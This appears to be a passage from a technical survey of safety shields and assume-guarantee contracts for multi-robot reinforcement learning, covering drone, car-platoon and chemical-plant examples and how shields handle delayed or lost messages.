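Melcer and colleagues also built a harder test, Flashlight, in which two robots on a grid must move at every step and normally see only adjacent cells. Each can turn on a light that shows the other robot up to five cells away for one step, after which the light has to recharge. A robot that remembers where it last saw the other knows roughly where the other can be now. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding* (Tripakis and Amato, 2024) gives an example in which the robot is still fairly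 certain of the other's position one step after the light, but has to act cautiously by the next step.

Of the methods tested, only the SAT method could find local shields for Flashlight. The table shows results on a 6 × 6 grid with random starting positions.

| Past observations used | SAT variables | Time to split the shield | Reward, recharge in 3 steps | Reward, recharge in 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
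| 0 | 15,106 | under 0.1 seconds | 65.4 | −23.8 |
| 1 | 602,990 | 3 seconds | 74.9 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 25.8 million | 273 seconds | 74.4 | 62.9 |
| Centralized shield | n/a | n/a | 84.7 | 76.9 |

Memory helps most when the robots go longer without information, but each additional observation remembered multiplied the number of variables by about 40. No shielded team collided. Unshielded teams earned about 83 points in both cases but had 5 to 7 violations per 100 episodes.

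On a 10 × 10 grid with a recharge time of 4 steps, the local shields with one past observation were too restrictive to be useful. The shielded team had a reward of −55, while an unshielded team had a reward of 50 but had about 6 violations per 100 episodes.

### Shields learned from collisions

The methods above need a model and a safety rule. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) trains a neural network to produce the lists without either, using only feedback on whether each joint action caused a violation.

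For each robot i, the network computes a score Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) between 0 and 1 for every action, and the robot's list contains the actions with scores above 0.5. To train these scores, the program combines them into a prediction of whether the joint action a is safe:

F(s, a) = max( D(s, a), minᵢ Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) )

D is another learned function, which takes the whole joint action as input. Suppose the network has learned the lists {0, 1} and {0} at the doorway. Drone 2 then has a score of 0 for flying, so the minimum is 0 for both (0, 1) and (1, 1). For the predictions to be correct, D has to be 1 for (0, 1), which is safe, and 0 for (1, 1).

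The remaining guarantee depends on this formula, which ensures that the prediction F is never lower than the lowest individual score. If F is correctly close to 0 for an unsafe joint action, at least one robot must have a low score for its own action, so that robot's list excludes it. Every combination of listed actions is therefore safe if the network has learned F correctly. The network also divides each robot's scores by that robot's highest score, so every list contains at least one action even if the network has learned F incorrectly.

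Nothing guarantees that the network learns F correctly, and training must include violations for it to learn. In tests on a grid map and in two kitchen layouts from the cooking game Overcooked, the number of unsafe actions per episode fell to zero during training. This is good evidence for those environments, but weaker than a proof covering every state.

The method also assumes that every robot observes the full state and that every state has at least one safe joint action. The second assumption fails when a drone is too close to a wall to brake in time. Melcer and colleagues suggest training the network to also treat moves into such states as unsafe, but leave this for future work.

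### Shields written as processes

Past observations cannot help a robot whose observations never change, such as the one in the two-cell corridor. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give each local shield a memory that can also follow a plan. A designer writes the plan as a shield process, using a small language:

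- "Sh . P" means that the next state must be in the set Sh, after which the process continues as P.
- A guarded choice continues as one process if the current state is in a set g, and as another if it is not.
- Recursion repeats a process.
- "idle" ends the process successfully, and "fail" ends it unsuccessfully.

Their first example has two blind robots on a small grid, each with its own target. The process is

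if the state is in g: Sh₁ . Sh₂ . Sh₃ . idle; otherwise: fail

Here g contains the starting arrangement, and the sets Sh₁ to Sh₃ describe three safe steps that bring both robots to their targets.

A program compiles the process in three stages. It first turns the process into an automaton that tracks which step of the plan comes next. It then builds a global machine whose states pair a position in the plan with the set of arrangements the robots might be in. For each step, the program finds the joint actions that lead from every such arrangement into the required set, and keeps the largest product set among them.

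Finally, it projects the global machine onto one local machine per robot. Each state of a local machine is a belief, the set of global machine states that fit everything the robot has observed so far. For each belief, the local machine lists the actions that the global machine allows that robot in every state of the set, ignoring states where the process has already failed.

The blind robots observe nothing useful, but their local machines still advance at every step, so each robot has one list of allowed actions for each of the three steps. A memoryless shield could keep both robots safe by making them stay where they are, but it could not change their lists as the plan progresses. Yang and Yoshida checked the compiled shields with PRISM, a program that computes probabilities in such models. Whatever the robots' policies chose, there was zero probability of a collision or of a shield leaving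 a robot with no allowed action.

### When a local shield has no action to offer

Yang and Yoshida tested two general processes on random grids, since a plan for one starting arrangement is of little use to robots that may start anywhere. The conservative process requires only that the next state be safe, at every step. It does not distinguish between arrangements, so its lists of allowed actions must suit many at once, and it often makes robots stay where they are. The permissive process has a separate branch for every combination of observations the robots can make, which leaves more actions available.

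The robots chose at random from their lists, so the results reflect the shields rather than a policy's skill. The observation radius is how far a robot can see, in cells. All three grids contained obstacles.

| Robots and grid | Radius | Collisions without a shield | Targets reached, conservative | Targets reached, permissive | Shield failures, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two on 4 × 4 | 0 | 72.7% | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
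| Two on 4 × 4 | 1 | 72.7% | 5.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
| Two on 4 × 4 | 2 | 72.7% | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| Three on 3 × 3 | 1 | 98.6% | 1.7% | 29.2% | 36.3% |
| Three on 4 × 4 | 1 | 96.9% | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |
| Three on 4 × 4 | 2 | 96.9% | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |

Neither shield allowed a collision in any setting or in a smaller test with trained policies. The conservative shield always offered an action, but its robots rarely reached their targets. With three robots on the 4 × 4 grid, the permissive shield failed to offer any action in 41 percent of runs at radius 1 and in 2 percent at radius 2. A robot that sees farther has fewer arrangements in its belief, so its list has to suit fewer.

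The collision count of zero therefore does not mean that the team could always continue safely. A drone in flight has to do something when its list is empty. It could hover, but its shield can no longer guarantee that this is safe. The tests also counted a collision only when robots ended a step in the same cell, so two robots could swap cells without a collision being recorded.

### Local in flight, global before it

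Except for the learned shields, these methods build a model of the whole team before they split it. The centralized shield that Melcer and colleagues split in 2022 had 71,130 states for two robots on a grid before they removed duplicates. Both the size of the centralized shield and the time needed to split it grow exponentially with the number of robots.

Yang and Yoshida's machines can become even larger. A global state contains a set of arrangements, and a belief is a set of global states, so the worst-case size is doubly exponential. Far fewer states are usually reachable, but their largest test had only three robots on a 5 × 5 grid.

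Splitting the shield can still leave each robot with a local shield far too large for a small drone. When every robot observes the whole team, each local shield must store a list of allowed actions for every joint position. For eight robots on 25 cells, at one bit per action, this takes about 95 gigabytes per robot, compared with 7.5 petabytes for the centralized shield. A robot that observes only nearby cells needs fewer lists, as long as its shield does not store many past observations.

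The learned shields avoid this step because the network scores each robot's actions separately. Eight robots with five actions each require 40 scores, instead of 390,625 for all their joint actions, but the learned shields lose the proof as a result.

The robots exchange no messages in flight, but they must all load shields from the same split. At the doorway, drone 1 could load its list from {0, 1} × {0} and drone 2 from {0} × {0, 1}. Each split is safe on its own, but this mix allows both drones to fly, and they could collide. A visiting drone without a matching shield creates the same danger, because each list is safe only if the other robots keep to theirs.

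## Contracts that let each robot rely on the others

For some tasks, no robot can keep its part of the safety rule if the others may do anything. The engineer can handle these tasks with assume-guarantee reasoning, computing one robot's shield on the assumption that the other robots will keep certain promises, which their own shields enforce. The promises are fixed before the flight, and the robots exchange no messages in flight to keep them.

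### A proof rule for a chain of components

The notation ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ means that every system that contains component C and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the guarantee G. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) describes the simplest rule of this kind, for two components. If the first guarantees G₁ on its own, and the second guarantees the safety rule φ whenever G₁ holds, then the two together guarantee φ. For a chain of n components, the engineer proves

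⟨true⟩ C₁ ⟨G₁⟩

⟨G₁⟩ C₂ ⟨G₂⟩

…

⟨Gₙ₋₁⟩ Cₙ ⟨φ⟩

and may conclude that all n components running together guarantee φ. "True" stands for no assumption at all. Each line is a separate check that involves only one component.

The classical rule applies to finished programs, but a learned policy keeps changing during training. Brorholt and colleagues therefore apply the rule to shields in the 2024 study that tried to compute a centralized shield for three cars. Robot i's shield enforces a promise φᵢ whatever the policy proposes, and it can be computed on the assumption that promises φ₁ to φᵢ₋₁ hold. All the promises together must imply the team's safety rule.

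### A platoon of ten cars

Their main example is a line of ten cars. The front car accelerates and brakes at random. Each of the nine cars behind it has a policy that chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s² once per second. Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, so cars can reverse, and every gap must stay between 0 and 200 m. After a collision, both cars stop and no longer respond to their controllers. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) had already shielded a similar platoon, but one learning program controlled all the followers.

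Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Suppose its shield must keep only that gap within the limits. Such a shield exists for the rear car but not for a car in the middle, because the car behind could hit the middle car and leave it unable to move. The middle car then could not stop the car ahead from reversing into it or driving more than 200 m away. Observing the gap behind would not help, because the middle car cannot make the car behind it brake.

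The missing shields exist once each car may assume that the car behind will not hit it. The rear car has no car behind it, so it needs no assumption. Its shield keeps it from hitting the car ahead, whose own shield relies on that guarantee, and so on up to the front. Brorholt's group note that human drivers reason the same way.

### Why nine small games replace one large one

Each local shield works in a projection of the state, which keeps only a few variables. For the shield to be safe, its model must include every change in those variables that the full system allows. An observation counts as safe only if every full state that fits it is safe. The platoon's rule carries over to the local shields in full under this condition, because each gap is a variable that one of the cars observes.

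All nine followers have the same observations and rule, so one computation provides shields for all of them. The table gives the number of combinations of speed and gap, with speeds in steps of 2 m/s and gaps in whole meters.

| Shield | Variables | Combinations | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One follower, gaps up to 50 m | 3 | 12,500 | 3 seconds |
| One follower, gaps up to 200 m | 3 | 51,000 | 6.5 seconds |
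| Centralized, three cars, gaps up to 50 m | 5 | 9.8 million | 78 minutes |
| Centralized, three cars, gaps up to 200 m | 5 | 162 million | under 3% complete after 12 hours |
| Centralized, ten cars, gaps up to 200 m | 19 | 5 × 10³² | not attempted |

Adding a car multiplies the size of the centralized game by about 3,200. With local shields, the new car only needs a copy of the shield that the others already use.

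The second case study is a chemical plant with ten production units, each with its own storage tank. A unit can open or close its three inflows but cannot stop other units or consumers from drawing on its tank. No tank may overflow, and the tanks of units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must not run empty. Unit 9 can buy from only one outside supplier, which cannot always cover the demand, so it has no local shield unless the units that feed it keep some stock. The contracts therefore require every unit to keep its tank from running empty, although the plant's rule applies only to units 9 and 10.

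Units 1 to 3 rely on no other units, units 4 and 5 rely on those three, and later units rely on earlier ones. Two kinds of shield were enough, one for units with a single outflow and one for units with two. Computing both took less than a second in total. Each shield covers one tank volume and a shared clock, whereas covering all ten volumes together in steps of one liter would give about 10¹⁷ combinations.

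### Training one robot at a time

Contracts can also simplify learning. Brorholt's group define agent i as dependent on agent j if changing j's policy can change the probability of what i observes. Their method, cascading learning, first trains an agent that depends on no other. It then fixes that agent's policy and moves on to an agent that depends only on those already trained.

In the platoon, a car's observations depend only on the cars ahead, because the shields prevent the car behind from hitting it. Training therefore starts with the car directly behind the front car and moves backward, in the opposite direction to the promises. Each car trains on the same distribution of observations that it will meet in the finished team, because the cars that have yet to train cannot affect what it observes. Each policy has three inputs and three actions, whereas a single policy for all nine followers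 would have 19,683 joint actions.

The next table compares costs. In the platoon, the cost is the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds, and in the plant it is the money spent on outside supplies. MAPPO, a widely used algorithm that trains all agents together, ran without a shield but with a penalty for violations.

| Training method | Shield | Lowest platoon cost | Lowest plant cost |
|---|---|---|---|
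| One policy for all agents | yes | slightly below 71,871, the cost of random actions | 292 |
| Cascading learning | yes | 26,435 | 172 |
| MAPPO | no | 16,854 | 291 |

The platoon cost of cascading learning corresponds to an average gap of about 29 m. The best MAPPO policy kept gaps below 19 m on average but risked a crash. Many other MAPPO runs ended with costs above 100,000 because of the penalties. The comparison with MAPPO combines the effects of the shield and the training order. The first two rows isolate the effect of the training order, since both methods used the same shields and learning algorithm.

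Brorholt's group prove that the resulting policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no change can lower one agent's cost without raising another's. The first agent's cost depends only on its own policy. If no other policy matches its lowest cost, any change that raises no agent's cost must keep that policy. With the first policy fixed, the same argument applies to the second agent, and then to each later agent in turn.

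The proof requires that every training run find the best policy and that this policy be unique. If two driving styles gave the first follower equal costs, it might learn the jerkier one and make driving worse for the cars behind it. Even when each best policy is unique, the total cost may not be the lowest possible. The first follower might brake and accelerate hard to gain one meter, even though each of the eight cars behind it loses two meters as a result.

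### When reliance forms a loop

In the platoon, the chain of guarantees starts with the rear car, which relies on no other car. Suppose instead that two drones fly toward each other in a corridor, and each guarantees that it will never hit the other. The engineer computes drone 1's shield in a model that assumes drone 2's guarantee and therefore contains no collisions. No action is dangerous in that model, so the shield allows every action. Drone 2's shield allows every action for the same reason. Each shield is correct under its assumption, but neither prevents the drones from colliding.

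Brorholt's theorem excludes such proofs by letting each robot rely only on those earlier in the order. The engineer can sometimes restore an order with a stronger promise. If two drones each promise to stay in the right half of the corridor, each can keep its promise without relying on the other. But this does not work for drones that follow one another in a loop around a building, because each needs the promise of the one behind it and none can come first. Cascading learning is stricter and rejects any two drones that react to each other, because they depend on each other even if both keep right.

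Loops are also a problem for controllers in continuous time. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) notes that local guarantees do not automatically imply a guarantee for the whole system, because the implications can be circular. In *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems*, Liu, Saoud and Dimarogonas (2023) prove that agents need only satisfy their contracts in a weak sense if their physical influence on each other forms no cycle. With cycles, their result requires a stronger form of satisfaction, in which each guarantee holds slightly longer than the assumptions behind it.

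### Certifying all the promises at once

Adalat and colleagues avoid the need for an order by checking the whole tuple of promises together. A contract in their method contains one LTL safety formula per robot, and the formulas together must imply the team's rule. A program turns each promise into an automaton. It then builds a game whose states combine the state s of the environment with the state of every automaton:

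x = (s, q₁, …, qₙ)

The fixed-point computation looks for product sets of actions:

W₀ = all game states

Wₖ₊₁ = { x : no promise is broken in x, and some non-empty product set U has succ(x, a) ⊆ Wₖ for every a in U }

A contract is certified if the starting state survives. In each surviving state, the program picks a product set whose lists contain as many actions in total as possible, and gives each robot its own list. When blue is in cell 3 of the six-cell corridor and orange is in cell 4, the lists {left, stay} and {stay, right} contain four actions in total, as do {left, stay, right} and {right}. The program breaks the tie by choosing the pair that allows more joint actions. The first pair allows four and the second allows three, so it chooses the first.

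At the doorway, where 1 means "fly through", a shield that makes no assumptions about the other drone allows each drone only 0. Suppose drone 2 promises G(p₂ = 0), where p₂ is its choice. This promise alone implies that the drones never both fly. The promise's automaton enters an error state as soon as drone 2 chooses 1, so the computation rules out (0, 1) and (1, 1). The remaining joint actions form the product set {0, 1} × {0}, which includes (1, 0).

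A split centralized shield can provide this same right of way. A contract can also make the right of way depend on events, as in "drone 2 waits until drone 1 has passed". The pair of lists can change once drone 1 has passed.

Circular reliance is sound here because the proof works by induction over time steps. At the start, no robot has broken a promise and the state is in the winning region. If every robot picks an action from its list, the joint action belongs to the product set, so every possible next state is also in the region. The computation checks the robots' actual joint outcomes, including the collisions that the flawed corridor proof excluded by assumption.

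A single joint action counts as a product set, so the computation deletes exactly the states that an ordinary centralized safety game would delete. The drawback is the size of the game, which must cover the joint states of all the robots multiplied by the states of the promise automata. Brorholt's method avoids this growth by working with a few variables at a time.

### Choosing among certified contracts

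Before training, the program tests many candidate contracts and stores those it can certify. All of them are safe, but some allow the team to earn much more than others. A selection algorithm called a bandit chooses between them during training, in the way a gambler might choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. It keeps one contract in force for a block of 5 or 10 episodes, records the average return, and then picks the contract with the highest value of

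average return + β √( ln(1 + N) / N_C )

N_C counts the blocks in which the team has used contract C, and N is the sum of these counts, or 1 if the sum is smaller. The second term favors contracts that the team has rarely used. All the counts and returns shrink by 5 percent after each block, because old results came from less experienced policies.

With β = 1, a contract last used 80 blocks ago has a bonus of about 14. In one test task, a robot earns only 1 point for reaching its target, so the bonus keeps the team returning to poor contracts. For another task, the researchers set β to 0 to avoid this.

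The bandit may switch contracts only when an episode ends and the robots return to their starting positions. Suppose drone 1 is in the doorway under a contract that makes drone 2 wait. If the team switched to a contract that gives drone 2 the right of way, drone 2 might fly in. The new contract's certificate covers only its starting states and the states that its lists can lead to, which may not include the current state. Without episode resets, a team in flight would have to keep its contract until it reached a state that the next contract covers, such as a hover at known positions.

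Adalat's group prove that if the library contains a contract compatible with the team's best safe policy, the best policy available under the library is equally good. They do not prove that the bandit will find that contract or that the robots will learn that policy.

### Six tasks with two or three robots

The evaluation compares 15 algorithm variants on six tasks. In this study, an ordinary local shield must be safe against every possible action of the other robots.

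| Task | Learning robots | Safety rule | Ordinary local shields | Contracts tried | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | 2 | keep gaps within limits | exist | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector | 2 | keep reserved routes clear | none | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland | 2 | no deadlocked trains | exist | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | no failed attempts to collect food | exist | 4,097 | 390 |
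| Pressure Plate | 3 | the runner always has a way back | none for this rule | 2 | 1 |
| RWARE | 2 | empty robots make way for loaded ones | none | 1,369 | 16 |

In Pressure Plate, two robots hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. A door closing behind the runner could cut off its way back, so the ordinary shield uses a stricter rule that keeps the runner out of the doorways altogether. In the certified contract, the other two robots guarantee that they will not leave their plates before the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can go through. Neither guarantee relies on the runner, so an ordered method could probably use the same contract. In the warehouse task RWARE, by contrast, whether an empty robot clears the way can depend on what both robots do in the same step.

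Robots with contracts earned more reward than robots with ordinary shields in settings where ordinary shields could work with the original rule. With contracts, returns came close to those of a shielded centralized learner, in which one network chooses every robot's action. These results come from three training runs per setting. The study did not compare contracts with Melcer's method, which splits a centralized shield and can work where these ordinary shields do not exist.

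The instances are small. The platoon has one lead car and two followers, as in Brorholt's centralized test, but speeds are limited to 0 to 2 m/s and gaps to 20 m. With speeds in steps of 2 m/s and gaps in steps of 1 m, this gives 2,888 combinations instead of 162 million. Training with contracts took between half an hour and just over an hour per run, about as long as training without them. These times exclude building the library. The study gives no figures for that step, so how long certification would take for larger teams remains unknown.

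### Finding the promises

Brorholt's group wrote their promises by hand and call finding them an art. Adalat's program searches for promises, but only among short formulas. These formulas cannot use the operator "weak until", which a promise such as "wait until drone 1 has passed" would need. In five of the six tasks, the search stopped at a preset limit. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) consider designing contracts much harder than using them, especially when the reasoning is circular. For linear systems, their *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* describes contracts by adjustable parameters and searches for the parameters and the controllers together. *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (2023) gives an algorithm that finds suitable contracts for two players whenever a cooperative solution exists.

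Software can also work out a missing promise from the known ones. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) gives an emergency-braking example in which a car keeps its speed within 0.5 m/s of the commanded value. The target rule limits the car's next speed to d − 1 m/s when an obstacle is d meters away. The supervisor that issues the commands must therefore promise to command at most d − 1.5 m/s, which is 3.5 m/s when the obstacle is 5 m away.

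Promises can also be probabilistic. Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, divide a team's task into contracts that each require a minimum probability of success within a time limit. If a task has five subtasks in sequence, and each succeeds with probability at least 0.99 given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole task succeeds with probability at least 0.95. Their teams completed every final test episode on three benchmarks. The method does not shield individual actions, and it assumes that idle robots do not get in the way of active ones. In their maze example, robots may share a cell, which hovering drones cannot do.

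### What the robots must agree on, and what one fault does

In both shield designs, the robots must agree on the promises before they start, and each robot must run the shield that enforces its own promises. With Adalat's bandit, they must also agree on the next contract at each switch. A robot doesn't need to know what the others will do next, but it must be able to work out its own current list from what it has observed.

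Certification does not check this last condition. Suppose drone 2 must wait until drone 1 has passed through a doorway, but a wall blocks drone 2's view of it. The contract can still be certified as safe, even though drone 2 cannot tell which list applies. The engineer then needs a different promise or a message from drone 1, and messages can be late or false.

How far a fault spreads depends on who relies on whom. If the shield of the fourth car from the back fails, the proofs for the three cars behind it still hold, because they cover anything the model allows the fourth car to do. The proofs for the followers ahead of it fail, because they depend on its promise directly or through other cars. With circular reliance, any promise may depend on any other, so one faulty robot can invalidate the whole certificate. If that robot takes an action outside its list of allowed actions, the team can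 leave the winning region, and the other robots' shields have no lists for states outside that region.

If drone 2 is faulty, it may fly through the doorway while drone 1's list still allows drone 1 to do the same, and they can collide. A shield that did not rely on the other drone would have kept drone 1 waiting. An engineer could repeat the certification once for each robot that might fail, treating that robot as an opponent, and keep only the actions that pass every test. At the doorway, only waiting passes, which is the restriction the promise was meant to remove.

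## Late, lost and false information about neighbors

Bad information about neighbors can break a team's safety guarantee even when every robot obeys its shield. Radio messages arrive late or get lost, and position reports can be wrong. If a shield treats an old position as current, it can approve a move into the neighbor's path. A sound shield instead replaces the neighbor's last reported state with the set of all states the neighbor could be in by now, and allows only actions that are safe against every one of them.

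### How far a neighbor can have moved

Suppose a neighbor can accelerate at up to a = 5 m/s² in any direction. If its last message is t seconds old and gave position p₀ and velocity v₀, the neighbor is now within ½at² of p₀ + v₀t. If the message gave only the position and the neighbor's top speed is 5 m/s, the neighbor is within 5t meters of p₀. The table gives these radii.

| What the last message gave | After 0.3 s | After 1 s |
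|---|---|---|
| Exact position and velocity | 0.225 m | 2.5 m |
| Exact position only | 1.5 m | 5 m |
| Position within 1.5 m, velocity within 1.5 m/s | 2.175 m | 5.5 m |

*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) used the error limits in the last row for eight outdoor drones with GPS. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, most of the uncertainty in that row comes from GPS errors rather than the delay.

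Let B be the set of joint states that fit the latest information. The shield may then allow

allowed(B) = { a : succ(s, a) ⊆ W for every s in B }

This list can be empty even when every state in B lies in the winning region W. Suppose a drone has to leave its cell, and a neighbor is about to enter from the left or the right. Each case has a safe exit, but no exit is safe in both. The safety game therefore has to use sets like B as its states, much as the local shields of Yang and Yoshida track beliefs. Since n states form up to 2ⁿ sets, engineers often restrict B to simple shapes such as balls or boxes.

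### When the messages stop

Each lost message lets the set grow, which leaves fewer allowed actions. Suppose a drone hovers in a corridor, and its neighbor last reported hovering 16 m ahead. The neighbor can accelerate at 5 m/s² to a top speed of 5 m/s. In each second, the drone can fly 3 m forward, hover or retreat 3 m, and it must stay at least 1 m from the neighbor. In this table, the drone hovers until it has to retreat, and the shield checks only the next second.

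| Silence so far | Farthest the neighbor could get in the next second | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 13.5 m ahead of the drone's first position | forward, hover, retreat |
| 1 s | 8.5 m ahead | forward, hover, retreat |
| 2 s | 3.5 m ahead | hover, retreat |
| 3 s | 1.5 m behind | retreat |
| 4 s | 6.5 m behind | none |

In *Safe Open-Loop Strategies for Handling Intermittent Communications in Multi-Robot Systems* (2017), each wheeled robot that loses communication computes how long it can continue in this way before it enters the area that the others could reach. The exact area has an awkward shape, so the method encloses it in an ellipse. The drone in the corridor can hover safely for 3.5 seconds.

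The drone runs out of actions because the model lets a faster neighbor chase it. No shield could prevent that collision even with perfect information, so the shield needs a guarantee about the neighbor's behavior that holds without messages. For example, a rule could require every drone to brake to a hover after one second without a message from a neighbor. The neighbor in the corridor could then accelerate for one second and brake for another, traveling 5 m and staying at least 11 m from the hovering drone. If the link fails only from the neighbor to the drone, the neighbor still receives the drone's position and keeps flying, but its own shield can use that position to avoid the drone.

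### Committing to actions before seeing their effects

If messages are late by at most a known number of steps, the engineer can build the delay into the safety game. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues compute post-shields this way in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023). With a delay of δ steps, the shield has the state from δ steps ago and a queue of the δ actions chosen since then, so the robot commits to each new action before the shield has observed the effects of those in the queue.

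Delay does no harm when every outcome is certain, as in the one-dimensional fence example, because the shield can calculate the drone's current state from the old state and the queued actions. Delay matters when more than one outcome is possible, such as when a neighbor may enter from the left or the right. A drone that immediately sees which side the neighbor takes can leave by the other, but with a delay of one step it has to choose before it knows the neighbor's side, so the state is no longer safe.

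The direct way to solve the delayed game is to include the queue in the state. With five actions and a delay of three steps, each original state becomes 125 states. *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (2023) compares this exponential method with a more practical incremental one, which Cano Córdoba's group use. The incremental algorithm solves the game without delay first, then with a delay of one step, then two, and so on. If the controller cannot win from a state with a short delay, it cannot win with a longer one, so the algorithm deletes that state before the next round. In the worst case, the complexity still grows as |S|^δ, where |S| is the number of game states.

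When the shield has to replace an action, it does not have the exact current state, so it computes every state that the queued actions could have led to and picks the safe action with the best average score over those states. The score is either robustness, the number of steps on the shortest path to an unsafe state, or controllability, the longest delay under which the state remains safe. The two scores mostly led to the same corrections, and robustness takes less computation for short delays.

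The researchers tested the shields in the driving simulator CARLA, with time steps of 0.5 seconds. In one scenario, two cars approach a crossing, and the shielded car observes the other late. The game has about 1.1 million states. Computing the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of one step, 48 for two and 167 for three. The next table covers a second scenario, with pedestrians at a crosswalk, and a grid world in which a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. The grid-world figures are averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps each, with shields that maximize robustness.

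| Delay in steps | Computing time, pedestrian scenario | Treasures collected | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 s | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 9 s | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 34 s | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 119 s | 26.8 | 122.0 |

No shielded car collided in the tests. With longer delays, the shields braked earlier and switched on and off several times in one approach, because the worst case they guarded against often did not happen. In the pedestrian scenario, the car sometimes reached states where the shield had no allowed action, which the researchers attribute to discretization errors. Because of these states, the proof does not guarantee safety in that scenario, although no violations occurred in the tests.

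*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also describes delay-resilient pre-shields.

A limit on lost messages works much like a limit on delay. If the link never loses more than k messages in a row, the newest message received is at most k steps older than usual. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) notes that Martin Fränzle and co-authors have covered this case and messages that arrive out of order. The paper itself extends delayed control to games with continuous time.

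Planners can also wait out a known maximum delay. In *Robust MADER* (Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues, 2023), a drone announces a new path, then keeps checking it against incoming paths for at least as long as the slowest message could take. It commits to the new path only if no conflict appears. In simulations, all the paths were free of collisions, compared with 83 percent for the next best planner of the same type. In flight tests, six drones flew at up to 5.8 m/s while communicating over a radio network with an average delay of 50 milliseconds and a maximum of 483. The safety proof requires that the delay never exceed the assumed maximum, and the method does not handle messages that never arrive.

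### Loss as a random event

Such limits are hard to find for small radios. In the outdoor flights by Phillips and colleagues, only about 60 percent of messages arrived. Delays averaged 0.3 to 0.6 seconds in one flight, and the slowest message in later flights took 2.8 seconds, or six steps of 0.5 seconds when rounded up. If the computing time for the two-car shield kept growing by a factor of 3.5 per step, a shield for this delay would take about two hours to compute.

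Twice a second, each drone in these flights computed a box containing the positions it expected it could reach in the next 4 seconds, broadcast the box and compared it with the boxes it received. If two boxes overlapped, the drone braked and hovered until the ground station cleared it to continue. This method does not use a safety game. In a test, the researchers ordered all eight drones to fly to the same point. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds in advance, and avoided them. Even if the 140 cases were independent, this result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2 percent.

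The simplest model of loss gives each message the same chance of getting lost, independently of the others. With a chance of 0.4, the probability that at least one of five messages arrives is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99

All five must arrive within the 4-second horizon. If each takes 0.5 seconds to arrive, the interval between them can be at most (4 − 0.5)/4 ≈ 0.88 seconds. Phillips and colleagues add the delay in this formula instead of subtracting it, but their interval of 0.5 seconds is short enough either way.

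A message also has to arrive early enough for the drone to brake. A drone that flies at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, so it must start braking at least one second before the predicted impact. At two messages per second, six can arrive by then, and the chance of losing all six is 0.4 percent.

Real losses often come in runs, for example when a building blocks the signal. Suppose the link is down 40 percent of the time, and once down, it stays down for the next message with probability 0.8. The average loss rate is the same, but the chance of losing six messages in a row is

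0.4 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.13

or about 32 times as high. A model that assumes independence would miss this, as it would with persistent gusts.

A probabilistic shield can include the radio link in its MDP. The state then contains the last message, its age and whether the link is up or down. At each step, either a new message arrives or the age increases by one, with probabilities estimated from flight logs. The shield computes the risk of each action as it does for wind.

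The engineer can also keep the shield's guarantee absolute for up to k lost messages in a row and calculate the chance of a longer run. If each message has an independent 40 percent chance of being lost, each link carries two messages per second, and k = 10, then any one link has about a 3 percent chance of a longer run during a ten-minute flight. Eight drones have 56 one-way links, so the engineer should expect one or two such runs per flight, each dangerous only if the two drones are close together.

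The guarantee also depends on how drones respond to silence. Phillips's drones brake only when they receive an overlapping box, so they do not react to a neighbor whose messages are all lost. Making every drone brake after one second of silence would fix this, but at this loss rate, two messages in a row fail 16 percent of the time, so the team would spend much of its flight braking.

### Policies trained with missing messages

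Learned policies can cope with losing many messages if they have a sensible substitute for them. In *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity*, Karakasis and Saad (2026) trained three simulated drones to map an area while links failed at random with probability 0.3. When a drone lost contact with all the others, a neural network predicted the missing information from earlier messages and the drone's own observations.

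| Information from the other drones | Average collisions | Area mapped |
|---|---|---|
| All links working | 10.3 | 92.4% |
| Missing messages predicted | 8.7 | 91.0% |
| No communication | 31.9 | 83.4% |
| Missing messages replaced by zeros | 54.9 | 70.3% |

These averages come from ten runs and vary widely, so the difference between the first two rows means little. The last row shows that the policy treated zeros as real information and did worse than with no messages. Shield software can make the same mistake if it stores a missing position as the point (0, 0, 0) instead of marking it as unknown.

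Ballotta and Talak (2024), in *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays*, also train a predictor, but for simulated robots that mainly have to avoid each other on the way to their targets. Each message contains the sender's state, its previous control command and a timestamp, and the predictor estimates where the sender is now. With the predictor, clearly more runs were free of collisions than with a controller trained without delays. However, a robot ignores a neighbor when all the data from that neighbor are too old. This keeps the controller's input manageable, but a shield has to assume that a silent neighbor could be anywhere it could have reached since its last message. In the paper's delay model, the average delay grows with the number of neighbors.

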